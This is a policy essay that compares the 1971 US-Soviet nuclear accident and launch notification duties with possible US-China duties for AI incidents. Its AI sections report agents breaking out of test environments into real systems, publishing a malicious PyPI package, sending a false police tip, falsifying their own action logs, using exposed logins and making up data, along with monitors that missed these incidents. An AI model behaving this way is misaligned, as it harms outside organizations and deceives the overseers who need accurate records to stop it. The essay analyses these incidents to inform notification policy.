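Article 1 covers what a government does before anything goes wrong. Article 2 applies once a safeguard has failed, or may have failed.

### What triggers the duties, and who owes them

The text published by the U.S. Department of State covers accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incidents involving a "possible" detonation, so the duty to notify can apply even if no weapon goes off. The theft of a warhead could qualify, since any use by the thief would be unauthorized. A launch that a president orders because of a false warning probably would not, because the order is valid and the government knows why it gave it.

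The duty to notify and the owner's duty to act on its weapon both apply "immediately", so neither depends on the other being completed first. In practice, leaders would send the message while a military team dealt with the weapon. The owner must try to prevent damage to anyone, so it could not comply with the article by letting a stray missile fall on a third country.

The article does not require the other country to help. If a Soviet bomber had crashed in Alaska, American soldiers would have surrounded the wreck before any Soviet team could arrive, and Washington would have been free to keep that team out. Moscow's "every effort" might then have been mostly advice on handling the bomb safely, which could have revealed part of its design.

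### A bomb lost in a crash

An accident five years before the agreement shows what rendering a bomb harmless can involve. On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft while refueling over the south coast of Spain. Three bombs landed around the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosive in two of them went off, scattering plutonium over the fields but causing no nuclear explosion. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took about eighty days to recover it.

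Rendering the bomb that landed intact harmless meant guarding it, making its firing system safe and taking it away. Most of the work on the bomb in the sea was the search, because until the Navy found it, nobody could be sure that a rival would not reach it first. The two bombs that had burst could no longer detonate, but they had already caused damage, and Article 2 does not cover the clean-up that remained.

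Palomares probably would not have met the article's threshold. The crash was an accident and a detonation was at least conceivable, but an explosion in a Spanish farming village would not have looked much like a Soviet attack on the United States. Two years later another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives went off again. Thule housed one of the radars used to detect Soviet missiles. A nuclear explosion there could have looked like the start of a war, so the case for notification would have been much stronger, even though the accidents were very similar.

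### A missile in flight

A missile leaves its owner much less time. American test missiles usually carried explosives on the airframe, which an officer could set off by remote control if the missile strayed off course. According to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to destroy all the missiles in midflight. General Thomas Power, who headed the command, objected that anyone who knew how a recall or self-destruct mechanism worked could use it to disable the weapon.

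The physicist Sherman Frankel disagreed in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction* (1990). He argued that such a system would add another safeguard against accidents, and that a government could secure it against an enemy who tried to use it to destroy missiles launched with authorization. Giving each missile a separate code, for instance, would keep one stolen code from disabling the whole force. But a flaw in the shared design could still affect every missile at once, and commanders would probably learn of it only in a war.

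Such a system would also have to work quickly. The rocket burns for only the first few minutes of a flight of about half an hour, and then the warhead separates and coasts toward its target. Explosives on the airframe are useless after that, so a system that could act later would need a device on the warhead itself.

Article 2 did not settle the dispute. It requires a government to make every effort to render the weapon harmless, but neither Article 2 nor Article 1 requires the government to build new equipment in advance. If an American missile had launched by accident, Washington could have complied with Article 2 by trying whatever means it had and sending a message, even if it could not stop the missile.

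### When the owner cannot stop the weapon

That message would have mattered more than one about a missile the owner could destroy. If the owner destroys a missile soon after launch, the other side's radars lose track of it, and the message explains an event that is already over. If the missile keeps coming, the other government has to decide whether to retaliate before it lands. Early warning sensors cannot tell whether an incoming warhead is armed, as *Launch Under Attack* in War on the Rocks points out. According to the article, an American president would have between zero and 20 minutes to judge the warning. *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024) puts the time at less than ten minutes.

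The missile's owner could warn the other government that there is one missile, that nobody ordered the launch, and where it will probably land. That government could then move people away from the target, try to intercept the missile, or at least hold back its own forces. Even if the missile still hit a city, the warning could prevent an exchange that would destroy the others.

An attacker would also claim that its launch was an accident. The claim is easier to believe about one missile than about fifty, and the sender can support it by keeping its bombers on the ground and its other missiles in their silos, where satellites can see them. Destroying the missile would be better evidence, because the other side could watch it happen. A government that cannot stop its weapon therefore has the least evidence to offer when it most needs to be believed.

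### Agents on the developer's own computers

"The Party whose nuclear weapon is involved" is easy to identify because governments own their warheads, but the equivalent party for an AI system may not be. On 4 August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The US could say that the incident was Britain's because a British body was running the model, and the UK could say that the model was American. A workable version of the duty would fall on whoever can stop the system, which depends on where it is running.

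An agent is easiest to render harmless when it runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can end the run, cancel the agent's passwords and keys, and cut its internet connection. A government can also order a company to act. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended use of its top models after the Trump administration blocked foreign access to them, according to a news report listed in OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026).

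A developer must notice an incident before it can notify others or stop the agent. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's system during a test. The model had made its assigned target unreachable and had tried eight times to quit, but a fault in the setup kept the session open. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the session ended only when the model reached its usage limit. Anthropic could have stopped the agent at any time, but it did not find the incident until August.

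If such an agent had entered a Chinese network, the United States could tell Beijing which systems to check, when the intrusion began and whether it had ended. Beijing could then repair the damage without treating the intrusion as an American intelligence operation. But it could not watch the agent being shut down the way it could watch a missile break up on radar. From outside, an agent that has been shut down looks the same as a dormant one, so the warning would be more convincing with records that Chinese technicians could compare with their own.

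### Code left on other people's machines

A program that an agent has placed on an outsider's computer may keep running after the agent is switched off, and usually only the computer's owner has the right to delete it. A hosting company can close an account and a software registry can take down a file, but neither can clean machines that have already downloaded the file. The developer can help mainly by providing information, because its records may show where the agent went and what it left behind.

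A foreign government could do more with this warning, because it can reach its own hospitals, banks and ministries more easily than an American company can. It would need the harmful file's name, the addresses the file contacts and a way to recognize it. A message reporting only that an accident had happened would calm the government but not help it find the affected computers.

### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

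The July disclosure shows that a developer may play only a small part in stopping an incident. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar behavior. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had entered three organizations' real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were doing hacking exercises in an outside partner's test environment. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

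Anthropic began the review on 23 July, saw signs of the problem and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so stopping the tests could prevent only new breaches. Different things had limited the damage at the time, and in one incident the model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Another involved a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The model had not chosen that company as a target, but it used login details from the infected machine to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package stopped new downloads but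 did not help the systems that had already run it.

On 27 July Anthropic told its testing partner, Irregular, and contacted the three organizations. It reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. It also told the PyPI team. In the account, Anthropic does not mention telling any government. If one of the three organizations had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have learned of the breach from a company's email or a blog post, without any explanation from Washington.

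The company also changed its explanation. In July it said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, and it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of this explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also added the January incident, which the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

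A company that corrects itself in this way may be embarrassed. The consequences are worse for a government, because a rival that had accepted "a simple mistake" as the explanation in July would have reason to doubt the next notice. The 1971 wording helps because it requires notice of "unexplained" incidents. A careful first notice would give the facts and say that the cause was still unknown.

Anthropic also added new barriers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks an escape attempt as it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asked outside testers to keep test environments off the internet by default and to check them before each test. These measures should help Anthropic notice incidents sooner, but they may not work. In September it found that a separate set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the event,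 would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to classify the events as not real.

### A stolen model

A developer can cut off someone who steals a password or key, because the model still runs on the developer's computers, but it can't cut off someone who steals the model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took the weights. The access had been open for several weeks, but the company contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

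A thief who has the weights can run the model on computers the developer does not control. The operators of those computers and the local police can stop it. A company in California has no power over a data center in another country, but that country's government may. A warning could achieve most in this case, because the government that receives it could look for the copy, order cloud companies to close the thief's accounts and prepare its networks for attacks.

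It would be awkward to notify a rival that a valuable AI model has been stolen, because the rival might prefer to find the copy and keep it, or might itself be the thief. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that would cover theft by third parties but leave incidents clearly caused by the other state to other mechanisms. That is sensible, but in the first days after a theft the victim may not know who was responsible. Washington would probably warn Beijing readily about a criminal gang but hesitate if the thief were unknown, which is when a misunderstanding is most likely.

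### An open-weight model that others have already copied

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can shut it down everywhere. The developer can withdraw the files and stop hosting the model, and a cloud company can remove it from rented machines, but copies on private computers remain. Government orders have the same limit. In July 2026, US members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported. Suspension would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but for a published model it would mostly stop the developer from making things worse.

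This is the closest AI counterpart to the missile without a self-destruct charge, and a warning is again the most useful step left to the owner. Because the model's existence is already public, the warning would have to report something new, such as the developer's discovery that the model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The other government could then repair the software, disconnect vulnerable equipment and ask its companies to watch for attacks. It would have to keep doing this for as long as copies were in use, whereas a missile lands within half an hour.

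Chinese companies have tended to publish their weights, as Transformer notes, so Beijing would often have to give this kind of notice. The notice would also need to be private at first, because a public warning about a dangerous ability would show criminals what to try.

### Whether a warning harms the sender

The main objection to any such duty is that a warning reveals weakness and invites blame. A government that reports an AI accident admits a failure, as it would with a nuclear accident, and may also reveal which company has poor security, which model can do damage and how little its officials know about either. The 1971 text does not prevent the recipient from using a notice against the sender, in propaganda or in a claim for damages.

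Recent disclosures support the objection. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint would oblige prosecutors to investigate (*Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*). In October Anthropic reported more incidents, including visa applications that one of its models had submitted to the State Department. The White House responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, a process it called "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The demand pairs the two duties of Article 2 within one country, though with no stated penalties. A company that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and would have attracted less attention.

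Admitting an accident is safer than leaving a rival to guess at intent and conclude that the attack was deliberate, even though the admission can look like weakness. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, people speculated for days about an unknown "external AI agent" until OpenAI said that the models were its own. The speculation did little harm, but it would have been dangerous if the target had been a defense ministry.

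A developer that delays notification can be blamed for the delay as well as the incident. In one of the October incidents, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. Earlier notice would also have been embarrassing, but it would have avoided that complaint.

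The reply is convincing when the other side would probably notice the incident anyway, as it would notice a missile. It is weaker when the incident would otherwise stay hidden. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had seen nothing, and a government in Anthropic's place would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet. The 1971 agreement mostly avoided this problem by covering only events that could start a war, which the other side would usually have some chance of seeing. A duty to report hidden AI incidents would need a different justification, which is that victims cannot repair damage they do not know about. Each government would have to accept embarrassment over its own accidents in return for hearing about the other's.

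## Reporting unidentified objects and interference with warning systems

Article 3 puts the duty to report on whichever government notices something strange, whoever caused it, while Article 2 mostly concerns the government whose weapon has gone wrong. If an American radar picked up an object that nobody in the command post could identify, and the sighting could lead to nuclear war between the two countries, Washington had to tell Moscow. This applied whether the object was Soviet, belonged to a third country, or was a false reading.

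### What the sensors showed

In 1971 the United States mainly used satellites and radars for missile warning. Infrared satellites, which had only just entered service, could detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England detected objects some minutes later, as they rose above the horizon. The Soviet Union had no warning satellites yet and relied on radars. A satellite detects something hot climbing from a certain place but loses it when the engine burns out. A radar measures position and speed, from which a computer can estimate where the object will come down.

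An unidentified object is a track that operators cannot match to any known object. A rocket carrying a satellite gives off the same kind of heat as a missile, and its early flight can look much the same. A spent rocket stage falling out of orbit comes down about as fast as a long-range warhead. A faulty component can also produce a track when no object is there. Operators can often settle the question by comparing sensors, since a fault in one radar should not appear on another, and the duty to report matters when they can't.

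Article 3 requires notification of detected objects only while they are "unidentified", so officers who were sure they were watching an attack would not have had to notify the other side.

### Why interference looks like an attack

Interference can have innocent causes, such as a power failure or a ship's anchor dragging across a cable. In May 1967 a solar storm jammed American warning radars, and officers at first suspected the Soviet Union. A hostile government could cause similar interference with a jamming transmitter.

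It is reasonable to suspect that interference precedes an attack, because an attacker gains a lot from blinding its opponent. A government that plans to launch on warning needs every minute it can get. Interference also removes reassuring evidence. A working radar that detects nothing is good evidence that no missiles are coming, but officers whose radar has failed cannot tell whether any are. Losing communication lines has the same effect, which is why Article 3 covers them too.

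### What a report gains and costs

A report gives the other government a chance to explain before either side acts. It also shows that the reporting government has not yet decided to retaliate. Article 3 does not require a reply, but an innocent government would have strong reason to send one. The most useful reply is one the reporting government can check. If Moscow answered that the object was a weather satellite about to enter orbit, American radars could confirm it within minutes. A reply that the Soviets had launched nothing would be less reassuring, because an attacker would say the same, though it might prompt American operators to look again for a fault.

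If the same object appeared on both sides' radars, both would have to report it. Each would then learn that the other had seen the object and was also looking for an explanation.

The drawback is that a report reveals what the sensors can do. The other side can estimate how quickly they detected the object from the time of the message, and their range from the position it gives. If one side launched several test rockets along different paths and the other side asked about only some of them, its silence about the rest might reveal a gap in its coverage. A report of interference may show a hostile government that its jamming worked.

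A government could reveal less about its radar by keeping its report vague, since Article 3 does not prescribe the contents. But Soviet officials could hardly identify an object without a rough time and place. Limiting reports to events that could lead to nuclear war probably does more to make disclosure acceptable, because on those rare occasions avoiding a war matters more than keeping radar range secret.

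### Probes of US government websites

Under the AI version of Article 3, a government that found unexplained AI agents in its networks would have to tell the other government and, in effect, ask whether the agents came from there. Washington would have difficulty answering, because it would first have to ask several companies, and the company responsible might not know the agents were its own.

In 2026 it took months to trace AI agents that had been probing American government websites. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site that holds civil rights data about schools. They also made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters. Apparently nobody had told them to hack anything. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues matched the requests to a question about school counselors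 and race-related bullying in four southern states, which was part of a public test of web research.

Their report came from Transluce, an AI research lab, which found the traffic in the public records of outside web services that the agents had used. The lab had already published evidence of similar activity going back to at least 6 March (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). OpenAI was meanwhile reviewing its own agents' behavior after the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce told the Department of Education about the probe on 25 September, a hundred days after it happened. The department seems not to have raised the matter with anyone before then, and its own review found no effect on its systems.

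The New York Times reported the story the same day. According to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, OpenAI said its agents had used login details found online to reach public Census Bureau data, and had shared public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on another website. The company was still investigating the Department of Education case and said it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. More than 10,000 of the June requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests they came from OpenAI, but anyone could have added it.

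Transluce could not establish that OpenAI's agents were behind suspicious activity involving the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Transluce also declined to attribute with confidence 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained hacking attempts. The agents making the requests were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

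Even a company that knows about an incident may be slow to report it. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had probed an Australian government site in June, as CNN reported. It notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

If the school data had belonged to a Chinese ministry and Beijing had asked Washington about the traffic in June, Washington could honestly have said only that it did not know and would ask the companies. A quick denial would have been worse than no answer if the company's records later contradicted it. But Beijing might never have asked, because a duty to report what a side detects does not help when that side has noticed nothing. Radar operators watch constantly for missiles, which are hard to overlook, whereas a busy public website receives automated requests all day, most of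 them harmless.

### Unauthorized access as a trigger

Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has suggested a simple trigger for notification. He told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that governments would probably notify each other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Governments could apply this trigger by establishing whether access occurred, without estimating the risk of war as the 1971 threshold requires.

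This trigger would fit the September cases poorly. It would probably count the Census Bureau case as unauthorized access, because the agent used someone else's login, even though the data was public and the harm was slight. It would not count the attempted break-in at the Department of Education, because the attempt failed. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* sensibly distinguishes between reading public information, using an exposed login and trying to exploit a security weakness. A trigger based on what the agent tried to do and how sensitive the system was would fit these cases better than one based on whether the agent got in.

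The word "autonomous" is also a problem for the government that finds the intruder, because it can see what the program does on its network but often can't tell whether a person is directing it. With the 1971 agreement's word "unexplained", the government could ask about the program before it knew.

Triolo said that both governments would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Under that arrangement, notices would come mainly from the side whose agent was involved, as in Article 2. Scott Bessent has described the channel similarly, as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a side's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither description includes a duty to report for the side that detects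 something. Such a duty would be worth adding, because a victim may notice an incident that the developer misses. Victims can also miss what the developer sees, as happened with two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered.

### Interference with the monitoring of AI

The nearest AI equivalent of a warning system is the set of tools people use to monitor and stop agents. The clearest case of interference is an agent that falsifies the record of its own actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do this, according to a Reuters report that VOA cited. Disabling a monitor or blocking a developer's command to end a run would also count. By analogy with the "communications facilities" in Article 3, the duty should also cover an attack on the US–China incident channel.

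Some bad behavior by AI agents should not count as interference with warning systems. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's review found agents that had hidden mistakes or made up data. The agents on the government sites often found ways around access limits. This is worrying, but the monitors may have been working throughout. A reasonable test is whether the people responsible could still see what the agent was doing and stop it.

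Another government has a practical reason to want this notice. A developer that has lost its records cannot say where its agents have been, so its government cannot reliably answer questions about them. But the notice would also reveal that a leading AI company could not see what was happening on its own computers, which would be valuable to a spy. Interference is also harder to detect than it is with radar, because radar operators can usually tell when their screens fill with noise, while a well-forged record looks like an ordinary one. The duty would probably arise rarely, and governments would be tempted to ignore it when it did.

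### Too many reports

Networks face intrusions constantly, so a duty to report every unexplained one would produce far more messages than officials could read. In November 2026 alone, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) listed breaches at an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA, the Agriculture Department's system for paying farmers and part of the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The FBI was investigating a hack of the national crime database. Canada found several weeks of suspected AI-assisted activity in its networks, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

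Automated tools add to the volume. Hackers adapted one of them, a Chinese engineer's defensive program called Artex, for attacks, and it can hit many organizations in quick succession, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*.

Companies can also send many reports that are not serious. OpenAI notified "dozens" of organizations after its review and said that some might find nothing to worry about, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. The company also warned that a notice did not mean a security incident had occurred (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). If governments exchanged messages like these on an emergency line, officials would soon stop treating each one as urgent.

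The 1971 restriction to events that could cause a nuclear war would certainly cut the number. None of the known probes of government websites comes close to meeting it. The November breaches probably don't either, although American officials suspect hackers linked to China. President Trump responded, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." He was not about to go to war over the intrusion, and his remark does not suggest he thought it called for a formal question to Beijing.

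But the 1971 threshold would exclude too much, including nearly every AI incident reported so far. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Outside a crisis, even such an attack would be unlikely to create a risk of nuclear war.

The threshold is also harder to apply to a network than to a radar. Radar officers can count objects and estimate where they will land, which gives them some basis for judging the danger within minutes. An intruder in a power company's computers might be a thief, a spy or a lost research agent, and investigators may need days to find out which. If governments reported every intrusion that could conceivably be dangerous, the flood of messages would return.

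A more workable rule would depend on where the agent was found. If one country found an unexplained agent in a nuclear command system, a missile warning network or the controls of a power grid, it would have to ask the other about it immediately. Technical staff could exchange summaries of less serious cases every week or month. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The rule would have to name broad categories of network, because a detailed list would show a rival where to look.

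Espionage remains a problem even under this rule, because spies are most interested in the same networks. An agency that finds an intruder may prefer to watch it secretly and learn what it is after, and asking the other government about it would reveal that it had been detected. If the intruder is a runaway research agent, asking does little harm because there is no spy to alert. But the agency usually can't tell which it has found, so it may well keep quiet until the intruder starts to do damage.

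## Advance notice of missile launches and of AI tests

Article 4 concerns launches that a government has scheduled itself, unlike the unplanned events in Articles 2 and 3, so the government can notify the other side well before the missile is detected. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the idea came from the American side during SALT.

### Launches that Article 4 leaves out

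Article 4 applies only if a missile will leave the launching country's territory and travel toward the other country. Many tests did not meet both conditions, so the article, read literally, did not require notice of them. Soviet crews could fire a long-range missile at the Kura range on the Kamchatka peninsula, thousands of kilometers from the launch site, without it leaving Soviet territory. American crews fired from Vandenberg in California toward the Marshall Islands, across the open Pacific but well south of any path to Moscow.

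Article 4 requires advance notice only of planned missile launches that will extend beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other party. Launches that stay within national territory or head elsewhere could still cause alarm. For its first few minutes, a Soviet missile bound for Kamchatka would have looked to a warning satellite much like one bound for Chicago. The wording also suits submarine launches poorly, since a missile fired from the open sea starts outside national territory and may be heading toward the country that launched it.

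Two later texts addressed part of the gap. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft about hazards on the high seas, including missile tests, but a warning could close an area without explaining why. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, would have required notice of all multiple launches of intercontinental missiles, and of single launches that went beyond national territory. This requirement did not cover submarine missiles, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, and the treaty never took effect because the United States did not ratify it.

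### The 1988 agreement

In 1982, President Ronald Reagan proposed advance notice of every strategic missile launch. Negotiators wrote this provision into the draft of START, the next treaty on strategic arms. In May 1988, the United States suggested signing the provision separately, much as Nixon had done with the accidents agreement in 1971. The two foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 31 May, three years before START was ready.

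Unlike Article 4, the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement covers any launch of a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever the missile's direction. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but may make that area as large as it likes. A notice stays valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within those days.

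The announced launch area, dates and impact coordinates let officers at a warning center check a launch as it unfolds. The first heat signal should come from the announced area on one of the announced days, and the landing point estimated by radar should then match the coordinates. If the missile is heading somewhere else, the notice no longer explains the launch. A government could in principle announce a test to disguise an attack, but the disguise would last only until radar had tracked the missile.

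The notices travel through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department in Washington and the other in the defense ministry in Moscow. The centers opened on 1 April 1988 with a dedicated satellite link for faxing documents, and each side writes in its own language. According to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, they carry routine notices and do not manage crises, for which heads of government keep the hot line. The centers also took over the notices due under Article 4. Messages are confidential unless the two sides agree otherwise, and either side may send extra ones as a gesture of goodwill.

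### Wider schemes after the Cold War

In 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile, and afterward both governments wanted to know about more kinds of launch. In June 2000 they agreed to build a joint center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock and share what their early warning systems detected, including launches by third countries. The center was close to the "joint systems" that Washington had ruled out in 1970. A second document, signed that December, would have extended notices to space rockets and many shorter-range missiles.

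Neither scheme ever operated. Talks stalled in 2001 over funding, taxes and legal liability, and Russia refused to go further while the United States kept expanding its missile defenses. The 1988 agreement meanwhile continued without reported disruptions. It needed no shared building and revealed nothing about either side's sensors, so the dispute over missile defense had little bearing on it.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 is a looser, voluntary code that asks its roughly 150 subscribing states to give notice of ballistic missile and space launches. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel have stayed out. The two countries with the largest arsenals have a poor record under the code. Russia sent notices from 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that others were not doing the same. The United States began in 2010 but promised to cover only the "majority" of its long-range missile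 launches, according to Fox News' *US agrees to notify other nations before launching ballistic missiles, satellites*.

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 (1971) | Missiles leaving national territory toward the other party | "In advance" | Not specified |
| US–Soviet agreement (1988) | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area |
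| Hague Code (2002) | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | No fixed minimum | General class, launch window, launch area, direction |
| China–Russia agreement (2009) | Missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions, and space rockets | 24 hours | Category, date and time, launch area, and impact area or, for space rockets, direction |

### China's notices

China has agreed by treaty to give Russia advance notice of missile launches, but it has not promised the same to the United States. Most Chinese intercontinental missile tests fly north or northeast, toward Russian territory, and Moscow pressed for an agreement, which the two governments signed in Beijing on 13 October 2009. As in Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, the duty to notify depends on the direction of the launch. China reports launches toward the west, northwest, north and northeast, and Russia reports launches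 toward the east, northeast, south and southeast. Each must also confirm a launch within 48 hours afterwards.

One unusual clause lets each side leave some launches unannounced, one in the first five years and two a year after that. This weakens the system, because an unannounced Chinese missile might be a permitted exception or something worse. But a military that relies on concealment might not have agreed without the clause. The two governments have extended the agreement to December 2030. Alberque and colleagues note that the launch directions it specifies matter less than they did, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly in orbit and could approach Russia from the far side of the globe.

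On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. No agreement required China to warn anyone, but it notified the United States and reportedly also Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that it had received no warning. China probably feared the reaction to such an unusual launch, so the notice is weak evidence of a change in policy. It does show that Beijing will warn Washington when a launch would be conspicuous and staying silent would do China more harm than giving notice.

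### Notices since New START ended

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia had already stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty in 2023, and the United States followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

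The 1988 agreement is separate and still in force, and both governments seem to be complying with it. In December 2024 Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's missile forces, said each side was giving the other at least 24 hours' warning, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 12 May 2026 Russia tested its Sarmat heavy missile. When asked whether Moscow had notified other countries, the Kremlin's spokesman answered "of course", according to Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026). Brasil 247's *Putin anuncia teste com o "míssil mais poderoso do mundo"* says such notices go automatically through the national risk reduction center.

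Because the notices are confidential, this evidence comes largely from the governments themselves. But each side's satellites would detect an unannounced launch by the other, and neither government has publicly accused the other of one. Russia also warned Washington in 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. This was an attack rather than a test, and the notice was useful because the Americans then knew that the missile was not meant for them.

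Beijing has no such right to notice from Washington. Late on 17 November 2026, shortly before President Trump was due to meet Xi and Vladimir Putin, the US Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III from Vandenberg. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that the test was "scheduled years ago and is not in response to world events". The 1988 agreement entitled Moscow to a day's warning of the launch, but Beijing had to rely on whatever Washington chose to tell it.

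### Training runs, and the rules for reporting them

Advance notice of a missile launch is useful because the other side can see the launch and could mistake it for an attack. A large AI training run is also an obvious thing to announce, but it meets both conditions poorly. It takes place inside a data center over weeks or months. Satellites may detect the building's size and the heat it gives off, but an ordinary run sends nothing into another country's networks. A rival might worry about the resulting model, and the researcher Christian Ruhl has proposed giving notice of training runs. But a duty officer in Beijing would not mistake a run for an attack in progress. Training in which agents practice on live websites, however, raises the same problems as a test.

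The United States once required developers to report training runs to their own government. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

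Since then, American requirements have mostly applied to releases and incidents. California's September 2025 law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold to determine which developers it covers, but it requires them to publish safety frameworks, describe a model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state. The White House's October 2026 demand also concerned incidents. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring advance notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ operations, or after learning that it will. In China, companies register public chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator before launch.

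All of these are reports from a company to its own authorities. They help the state decide whether to look more closely at a model, which is not the purpose of Article 4. Computing power was a convenient trigger for these reports because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It would be a poor trigger for notices between governments because it does not indicate when a model will interact with anything abroad, and because a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking skills after the main training run with little additional computing.

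### Releases

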